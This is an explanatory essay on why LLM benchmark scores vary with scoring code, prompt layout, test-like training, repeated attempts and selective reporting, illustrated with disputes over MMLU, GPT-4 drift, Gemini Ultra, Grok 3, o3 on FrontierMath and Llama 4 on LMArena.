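MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the testing software. Meta had adapted code from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, while the leaderboard used a library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Hugging Face also tried a third version, from Stanford's HELM project.

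All three used the same questions and put five solved examples before each one. They differed in how they got an answer out of the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a tester can use those probabilities in several ways:

- The Berkeley code looked only at the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable of them, even if the model preferred some other word.
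- HELM let the model write its most probable token and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's library compared whole answers, meaning the letter followed by the text of the option.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so in practice the software adds their logarithms:

log P(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …

Each term is zero or negative, which puts long answers at a disadvantage unless the tester divides by the number of tokens. The results for five of the eight models were:

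| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's method lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points, raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by about seven, and moved Falcon-40B from third place to first, so no fixed correction could convert one method's scores into another's. Hugging Face pointed out that someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with the leaderboard's software would have concluded that the training had gone badly wrong.

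Hugging Face compared three complete MMLU implementations, so its table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the scoring method. EleutherAI's prompt also left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". A forum post, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, attributed a loss of about five points in LLaMA models' scores to a fault in how the library split text into tokens. EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their MMLU test to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

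Neither method is obviously right. The Berkeley code gives credit to a model that would not have answered with a letter, which may inflate weak models' scores. HELM marks the same behavior wrong, although the model may have been able to identify the correct option. In 2024, Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers still reported MMLU scores with non-standard prompts, as Google did when it launched Gemini Ultra.

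### Changing only the layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompt. They wrote a grammar that could change capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after a label such as "Passage:" and the numbering of options, while the wording of the labels and the solved examples stayed the same. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and three sizes of LLaMA-2, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

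With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. On a fifth of the tasks, every LLaMA-2 setup had a gap of at least 15 points. Larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate these gaps.

Layout also changed which model won. Sclar and colleagues took cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points, then switched to another layout. About 14% of the time, the other model then led by at least two points. In three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so two testers using different layouts would have reported reliable wins for different models.

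Using one prompt layout for every model doesn't solve this, because the layouts that suit one model often don't suit another. In the two-by-two grid, this is an interaction between model and layout. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible layouts. They also warn that researchers who ignore layout may credit an improvement to training data, model size or architecture when the layout changed too.

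### How much prompts still matter

Newer models are less sensitive to prompts and settings, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that four popular testing libraries still ran GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1. (Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its tokens.) OpenAI's simple-evals library also used different standing instructions for different models. Yet the scores developers reported matched independent runs. The six-point spread Epoch AI got from gpt-oss under different settings is also unremarkable, because a score on such a short test has a standard error of about three points.

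The company hosting the model caused more problems. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this experiment. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, which performed the same at all three levels. Someone unaware of the fault could have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help gpt-oss.

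Prompts matter more for models that don't reason before answering unless someone asks them to. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. One was HELM's standard prompt, which asks for an answer without reasoning. Another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and two more searched automatically for good instructions or examples. The averages for four of the models were:

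| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

OpenAI's o3 Mini, the only reasoning model of the six, gained least from better prompts, presumably because it already worked through problems without being told to. It led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by six points with the standard prompt and by about three with the best prompts. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, its lead was 13 points with the standard prompt and disappeared with the best prompts. A reader who saw only the standard leaderboard would credit all 13 points to the model.

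Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when Aali and colleagues used each model's best prompt, but some of these changes are probably noise. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude finished ahead by 35.3% to 34.7%, but each score had a margin of error of about three points. The average gain from prompting is more certain. Choosing the best of five methods for each model raised scores by about six points on average, and the step-by-step prompt alone raised them by 5.7.

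In newer kinds of model, a prompt can affect scores more than the technique under study. Diffusion language models begin with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over many steps, in any order. Filling in several tokens per step is faster, and many papers propose ways to do this, supposedly without losing accuracy. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* that published scores for one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, differed by up to 9% on the same math test, even with the same decoding method and generation settings.

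They tested six of the faster methods with eight prompt templates: six for GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and two for a harder math test. A method called Elastic-Cache beat ordinary one-token decoding by 1.9 points with one GSM8K template and lost by 0.8 with another. On average, each of the six did worse than one-token decoding. Another GSM8K experiment used templates that differed in wording but not in meaning. A fast method scored 74% in 25 steps with one template, while one-token decoding scored 68% in 128 steps with another.

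A paper that tested its fast method with the first template and its baseline with the second would therefore report that its method was both faster and more accurate. But Zhang, Ren and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that parallel methods consistently underperform. The best of the six trailed one-token decoding by an average of 0.08 points in LLaDA-8B-Instruct and by half a point in a newer version of the model. A large speedup could still be worth such a small loss in accuracy.

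### The winner's curse

If the choice of prompt affects the score, testers will tend to try many prompts and report the best result. This exaggerates the score even when every prompt is equally good. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly with any of 20 prompts. On a test of 200 questions, each score would vary by chance, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the 20 errors were independent, the highest score would average about 76%. In practice, all the prompts are tested on the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated and the exaggeration is smaller.

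Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The large search budgets that Lucic and colleagues studied found settings that were really better, whereas with the winner's curse, some of the improvement exists only on the questions used for the search.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN. It starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a set of questions the search did not use:

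1. The tester splits the questions at random into two halves.
2. The first half gives each prompt a score s, and SIREN turns the scores into weights proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ controls how strongly it favors the best prompts.
3. The second half supplies new scores for the same prompts, and the tester takes their weighted average.
4. The tester repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.

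A further calculation estimates the uncertainty, including the uncertainty about which prompt is best. Separating the choice from the final measurement removes the exaggeration.

In tests with 11 open models on math and law questions, the winning prompt's reported score was about one to three points above the reference. However, that reference is the score of SIREN's own weighted mixture. The experiments set τ to 1 and measured scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so a prompt that scored ten points higher got only about 11% more weight. The mixture is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, whereas most people would deploy the best prompt. Part of the gap is the difference between a good prompt and an average one.

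In another comparison from the same experiments, the best prompt was picked on one half of the questions and scored on the other half, and the results were averaged over ten splits. This comes closer to measuring the curse. The winner's score, as usually reported, was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average in all four combinations of subject and search method. The choice of estimate can also change whether tuning appears to help. Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt. In one setting, the tuned version's score was 19.3% according to SIREN but 21.1% when picking and testing used separate halves. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison mixes estimation errors with differences between the reporting rules.

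An exaggeration of less than a point is small compared with the effects of layout or step-by-step reasoning, but it can still produce a false winner when two systems have close scores. A longer search on a smaller test would increase the exaggeration.

### Had GPT-4 got worse?

In July 2023, a prompt effect became international news. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including asking whether a number was prime. In the paper's first version, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had degraded the model to save money, and they took the drop as proof.

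Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version could reliably tell primes from composites. OpenAI's update had reversed the model's usual guess, which looked like a collapse in mathematical skill on a test containing only primes.

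The paper had also reported that GPT-4 got worse at writing code. But its test checked only whether the output would run unedited, not whether the programs were correct, and the June version had started adding extra text around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its behavior, or how it responds to a given prompt. Capabilities come mainly from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model much more frequently, which can change its behavior without removing capabilities.

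Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and also tested GPT-4 without the instruction to think step by step:

| | Plain question | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |

The June version was nine points worse on the plain question and 33 points worse with the step-by-step instruction. Most of the second gap arose because the model had stopped following the instruction. Its answers averaged four characters, down from 638 in March. GPT-3.5 moved the other way, improving from 49.6% to 76.2% with the same instruction.

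Even the 84% is weak evidence that the March version could test for primes. Chen and colleagues drew the composite numbers at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. The match may be a coincidence, but the test can't rule out such a shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor had prevented this shortcut by using only products of two primes above 30.

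The two sides also read the model's written reasoning differently. Asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed the primes it needed to try, from 3 to 139, and wrote that none of them divided the number. Chen and colleagues checked eight such answers and judged the logic mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the model was only pretending to check, because it never did the divisions.

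Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the paper gave no evidence of a loss of capability, but not that no capability was lost. In an October 2023 talk, they said that users now needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same abilities (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). They conceded that this is little comfort to someone whose software has stopped working.

### Training on the test task

Fine-tuning had changed how GPT-4 answered a test without clearly changing what it could do, and training can raise a benchmark score in a similar way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training "training on the test task". A developer might add exercises in question-and-answer form, or choose the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. Neither requires the test questions themselves, so this isn't contamination, and the researchers consider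 it acceptable or at least unavoidable.

To find out how much of the recent progress it explained, they collected 56 open base models (models not yet trained as chatbots) with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They divided them into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices late that year. Qwen's developers, for example, included instruction exercises in pretraining, and Llama 3's developers chose their data partly by its effect on benchmarks.

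Newer models often have more training compute, so a fair comparison must take compute into account. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes a threshold c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

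Next they gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math exercises for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had scored at the level of guessing gained more than ten points. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was about half a point or less on both tests.

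After the extra training, models with more training compute still scored higher, and the fit between compute and accuracy became tighter, so the training had not simply pushed all the models to the same ceiling. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked whether the training settings favored the older models. On MMLU, they searched for the best learning rate for the newer models and left the older ones with the standard setting, and the result barely changed. It also held when they moved the dividing date by two months in either direction, and in a separate set of 36 chat models.

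They then tried to reproduce the newer models' advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models on test-like exercises. The copies outscored the untouched originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When they trained both groups further on the same exercises, the difference disappeared.

### The same questions in another format

The clearest evidence about MMLU came from changing how the test asks its questions. ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format. The model doesn't see the options side by side. The tester computes how probable each one is as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable. MMLU shows all four options and asks for a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran all three tests both ways:

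| Test | Newer models' advantage, cloze | Newer models' advantage, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | none (0.1 points) | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag | none (1.2 points) | 11.4 points |
| MMLU | none (0.8 points) | 6.8 points |

The differences in the cloze column are not statistically significant. Each row uses the same models and questions in both formats. The newer models were mainly better at multiple choice, because if they had memorized the answers or known more, they should have had some advantage in the cloze format too. After equal training on multiple-choice questions, the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag shrank to about one point and were no longer significant.

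This also changes comparisons between developers. On MMLU and GSM8K, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than chance. After equal preparation, accuracy depended mostly on compute, and all three families followed nearly the same trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much newer models had raised the best accuracy available at each level of compute. Equal preparation reduced this gain to about a sixth on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

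### What equal training did not remove

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained that the old ones had become too easy and that some newer models showed signs of contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their experiment on five of the new tests, without adapting the training exercises to them:

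| Test | Advantage before | Advantage after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| BBH | 2.5 points | 1.5 points, not significant |
| GPQA | 1.4 points | 0.2 points, not significant |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | 0.0 points, not significant |

The newer models' advantage on GPQA disappeared even though the benchmark's creators restrict access to its questions. Restricting access protects a test from contamination, but models can still be trained on similar tasks.

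The newer models kept a significant advantage on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their exercises did not resemble these tests closely enough. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the exercises had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the advantage fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The math exercises contained less of the equation formatting that MATH uses, but the researchers did not test that explanation with a similar experiment. The newer models may also be somewhat better at difficult math.

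The causal conclusion is also uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how much test-like material each model saw. The analysis assumes that training on such material after pretraining has about the same effect as mixing it in earlier, and that there were enough exercises to prepare every model equally. The experiment with the older models supports both assumptions but can't prove them. It shows that test-like training can produce an advantage this large, but the newer models might have gained some of their advantage from better data of other kinds.

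### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability "emergent" when small models perform at the level of guessing and larger ones suddenly do much better. MMLU and GSM8K both showed this pattern. This makes gains hard to forecast, because models that all score 25% show no trend to extrapolate.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on multiple-choice exercises and measured the threshold c during the training. Before the exercises, models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training compute. After 64,000 exercises, the threshold was about 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly a twentieth as much. The share of variation between models explained by a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute rose from 63% to 95%. The threshold on GSM8K also fell by more than a factor of ten, though that took 320,000 exercises.

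An earlier explanation for the jump was the scoring rule. Accuracy gives no credit for moving closer to the right answer, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. The Brier score is smoother because it gives partial credit according to the probability a model assigns to the correct option. But the jump on MMLU remained with the Brier score and largely disappeared in the cloze format, which suggests that the small models lacked skill at answering multiple-choice questions more than they lacked knowledge.

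A report that says an ability appears at a certain scale can therefore attribute the ability to model size alone when it also depends on the training data. This mistake matters most when the ability is dangerous, because a small model that scores no better than guessing may need only modest extra training to do much better.

### Is it a real gain in capability?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, at 2,340 meters, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The winners did run faster in Mexico City, but their times were a poor guide to who would win at sea level.

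Most of the gain on MMLU is specific to the multiple-choice format. People use the test to measure knowledge, but the newer models showed no significant advantage in knowledge when the answer options were removed. The gain is useful to someone who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but people who ask open questions shouldn't expect a seven-point improvement. The older models already had the knowledge, and a different format was enough to bring it out.

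GSM8K is harder to judge, because it is supposed to measure skill at working through math problems, and a model that learns this skill from 600,000 exercises has learned something useful. But the newer models' original advantage was 25% of the gap between the best and worst models on GSM8K and only 10% of that gap on the much harder MATH Level 5. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to simple word problems, although the comparison is rough because most of these models did so badly on MATH.

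One practical advance also remains when models are given equal training. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute but about a ninth as many weights, so it costs far less to run. The two models look alike when compared at equal training compute. That is the right way to judge training methods, but it leaves out the running costs that matter to a user paying for answers.

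## 2023 to 2025: disputes over launch claims

Most of the mistaken credit described so far came to light in research papers, often years after the original claims. From late 2023, users and rival companies began to challenge launch announcements within days or weeks. Five of these disputes became widely known:

| Launch | Headline claim | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google, December 2023) | 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4 | Unequal settings |
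| Reflection 70B (HyperWrite, September 2024) | Better than GPT-4o on every benchmark tested | A result nobody could reproduce |
| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 93.3% on a math exam, ahead of o3-mini | Unequal settings |
| o3 (OpenAI, December 2024) | Over 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2% | Unequal settings and a different model at release |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, April 2025) | Second place on LMArena | A different model at release and selection among variants |

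Several of these disputes depend on how many attempts a model gets at each question.

### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right in a single attempt. Testers often grade several attempts separately and average the scores to reduce noise. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times and the tester grades only the most common answer. OpenAI calls this consensus and writes "cons@64" for a vote among 64 attempts. Best-of-n selection also starts with many attempts, but uses software tests, a second network trained to score answers, or the model itself to pick one as the answer.

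Suppose a model gets a certain question right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread over 20 possibilities with a 3% chance each. In 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes on average and each wrong answer about two, so the right answer almost always wins. On a test of such questions, the model would score 40% at pass@1 and close to 100% with voting. The model's weights are the same, but voting takes 64 times as much computing.

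Voting helps much less when the model often repeats the same wrong answer. If it gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 40%, a vote over 64 attempts is right only about a third of the time. Best-of-n selection can still work in that case, and even on much harder questions. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and a perfect judge would find that success. Real judges make mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller.

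OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch post for the reasoning model o1, reports all three kinds of score for one model. On the 2024 AIME, a math exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with single attempts, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. On GPQA-Diamond, voting added less than a point overall and slightly lowered the score on biology questions. Voting may have helped more on the AIME partly because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can scatter more widely than among GPQA's four options.

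Selection may matter even more for written proofs. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on newly held math contests. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose one by judging them in a knockout tournament. GPT-5 did best, with 38% of the points. One human grader, after looking through some of the raw proofs, estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the selection. This rough estimate suggests that most of the points depended on selection.

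### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

In its technical report *Gemini* (2023), Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU. Google called it the first model to beat the 89.8% that MMLU's creators estimated for human experts, and gave the previous best as 86.4%, OpenAI's figure for GPT-4.

GPT-4 had earned its 86.4% with five solved examples in the prompt. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning in 32 separate attempts. If enough of them agreed, Google took the majority answer, and otherwise it used the answer the model gave without reasoning. Nobody had to dig for this difference, because Google printed the other two combinations in the same table:

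| | Five solved examples | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |

Gemini Ultra trailed GPT-4 by 2.7 points under the simple method and led by about the same amount under the elaborate one, so a Shapley decomposition attributes roughly none of the announced 3.6-point gain to the model. As in the CORE-Bench grid, the average does not show a large interaction between model and method. The 32 attempts added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's. The GPT-4 row is also a little uncertain because Google copied the first figure from OpenAI and measured the second itself in November 2023, possibly on a newer version.

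Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, soon responded with Medprompt+, a procedure that combines the answers from many elaborate prompts with those from simpler ones. Its *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 reached 90.10% with this procedure, in a project that took a couple of days. The 0.06-point lead over Google's model is statistically meaningless, but GPT-4 scored almost four points above its usual result, so Google's headline lead had reflected prompting effort as much as the models themselves.

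Microsoft's comparison wasn't equal either, because it compared one company's best procedure with another's. Ordinary customers also couldn't have used Medprompt+, which needed confidence scores that OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Google had measured GPT-4 at 52.9%, while Microsoft reported 68.4% without solved examples in the prompt. Microsoft's MMLU chart is labeled with the November 2023 version of GPT-4, so a newer model may account for some of the 15-point difference on MATH.

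### Reflection 70B

HyperWrite, a startup that makes AI writing software, announced Reflection 70B on September 5, 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Shumer, called Reflection the world's top open-source model and wrote that it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested, as Davison recounts in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, further trained on synthetic examples from another startup, Glaive. It would write a first answer, look for mistakes and then correct itself.

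Outside testers could not reproduce the scores. One found that the model performed about as well as the Llama model it was built on, which would mean there was no gain to credit to the new training. Shumer apologized after five days.

Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, later published a post-mortem. He had found a bug in the evaluation code that inflated some scores, including those on MATH and GSM8K, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*. The bug therefore accounted for part of the gain that the announcement credited to the training method. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* reports that the developers had checked the model for overlap with the test questions, but a contamination check can't detect errors in grading. Chaudhary released the training data and evaluation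 code with the post-mortem, so outsiders could finally repeat the whole procedure.

### Grok 3 and the vote over 64 attempts

In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the launch post for the new model, Elon Musk's AI company reported 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, an exam only a week old. The post labels this result "cons@64". An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing it with a pass@1 score for OpenAI's o3-mini. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the single-attempt scores, which xAI had also published:

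| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | missing from xAI's chart |

Both Grok models trailed o3-mini when each model had one attempt. A reader would need the missing number to compare the models under voting.

xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that the company had followed OpenAI's own practice. This is half right. OpenAI's charts for o1 had also shown voting as a shaded extension of each bar, but they gave it to both models. In a later chart, as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI gave the voting bonus only to the older o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it anyway. xAI gave the bonus to its new product and withheld it from the rival.

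Balunovic and colleagues later ran Grok 3 mini and o3-mini under the same conditions, both at high effort and with four separately graded attempts per question. o3-mini led on the AIME by 86.7% to 81.7%, while Grok 3 mini led on HMMT, a harder university-run contest, by 74.2% to 67.5%. The margins of error were six to eight points, so the two models were practically tied.

The voting issue also doesn't undermine all of xAI's claims. xAI chose a comparison that made its model look dominant, but the model was competitive. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode, without the additional computing, beat o3-mini on the 2024 AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

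### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult, mostly unpublished math problems from Epoch AI. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, no other model had solved more than 2% of them. *Nobody's perfect* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings".

The first controversy was about OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned and funded the benchmark's 300 core problems, and that it had not made this relationship clear enough. OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI had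 kept back a separate set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer, who believed o3's score was legitimate but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

A developer can contaminate a benchmark even if it keeps a promise not to train on the problems. Balunovic and colleagues count using benchmark results to choose hyperparameters or models as contamination. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with FrontierMath.

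In April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, Epoch AI published its own test result for the model, a score of about 10%. OpenAI replied that it had tuned the released model for speed, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

This could not settle the question from January, because Epoch AI had tested a different version of o3 with less computing. The difference may have been very large. On another benchmark, ARC-AGI, testers had run the December version with both 6 and 1,024 samples per task, and the larger setting used 172 times as much computing. No outsider has published a FrontierMath run of the December version under Epoch AI's conditions. The 25% may have been a correct measurement of a system that nobody could buy, but 10% was the better guide for someone deciding whether to use the released o3.

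### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who enter a prompt and pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the ranked model was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for conversation. The version available for anyone to download was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the ranked model's expressive, emoji-filled style.

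Meta said that it experiments with many custom versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid this. The model's name also included "Experimental". LMArena responded that Meta had misread its policy and should have made the customization clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, changed its rules and added the downloadable version.

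That version allows an unusually clean comparison because the voters and the scoring method were the same. It ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Visitors evidently preferred the experimental model's answers, but it was a mistake to credit that preference to a model with different weights.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Meta also tested 27 private variants on LMArena in a single month before Llama 4 came out. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined two million LMArena contests and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked.

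LMArena turns votes into ratings on a scale where the gap d between two models gives the higher-rated one a probability of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, publishing the best of ten variants raised a developer's score by roughly 100 points. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Chance alone would produce a much smaller gain. If a model receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its rating has a standard error of about six points. Because of the winner's curse, the best of ten identical variants would then be rated about ten points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 13 points too high. The rest of the simulated gain must reflect real differences in how much voters like the variants.

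The part of the winning score that comes from luck is an error, and it shrinks as new votes come in. Choosing a variant that voters really prefer is ordinary product development, provided the company then releases that variant. Even then, a developer with 27 tries has an advantage over one with a single try, and a reader who sees only the winning score will credit the whole difference to better training.

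Private testing also gives developers LMArena data. Google's models had received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Training on these data is training on the test task, as in the earlier MMLU experiments. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues trained a model with different proportions of LMArena data. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

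The researchers recommend that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Several have a stake in the matter because they work at Cohere, which competes on LMArena. They began the study after noticing that their own model seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. They disclose both facts, and also that they submitted private variants themselves as an experiment.

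LMArena replied that any provider may submit more models for testing, so a company that submits fewer has not been treated unfairly. A policy open to every provider would address the complaint about access, although Singh and colleagues say the policy was not public and only some providers knew of it. Such a policy would not solve the statistical problem, because readers can't correct for selection without knowing how many variants a company tried.

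### Footnotes and paid-for computing

The developers did disclose a good deal. Google printed both methods in one table, xAI wrote "cons@64" in its post, Chen mentioned the aggressive settings, and Meta labeled its model experimental. But readers can usually learn from a footnote only that a comparison is unequal. Google's table contained all four combinations of model and method, so readers could also make an equal comparison. xAI left out one of the numbers needed to do this, and OpenAI announced o3 without releasing a model that others could test.

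Developers can also argue that extra computing is a legitimate part of a product, just as a better harness is. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points with carefully selected submissions, compared with an estimated 156 for randomly selected ones. The rules permit this selection, so 213 is a fair result for the whole system. The model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, far more than any human contestant gets.

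This argument works best when customers can buy the setting at a known price. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* complained that nobody outside the company knew the computing cost behind the reasoning scores reported at Grok 3's launch. Without that cost, a buyer can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from more spending on computing.

After the Grok 3 dispute, xAI's charts drew criticism again when it launched Grok 4 in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* called some of them misleading. They included results obtained with a Python tool on contests meant to be solved by hand, and xAI had graded another contest itself without much transparency. Epoch AI said these faults did not change its overall conclusion about the model.

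Giving every model one attempt doesn't fully equalize compute either, because a reasoning model can generate more reasoning within that attempt. In tests by Balunovic and colleagues, o3-mini scored 48% on the 2025 AIME at low effort, 77% at medium and 87% at high, all at pass@1. The high setting cost almost six times as much as the low one. The gap between those two settings, under the same model name, is more than twice what voting had added to Grok 3's score.

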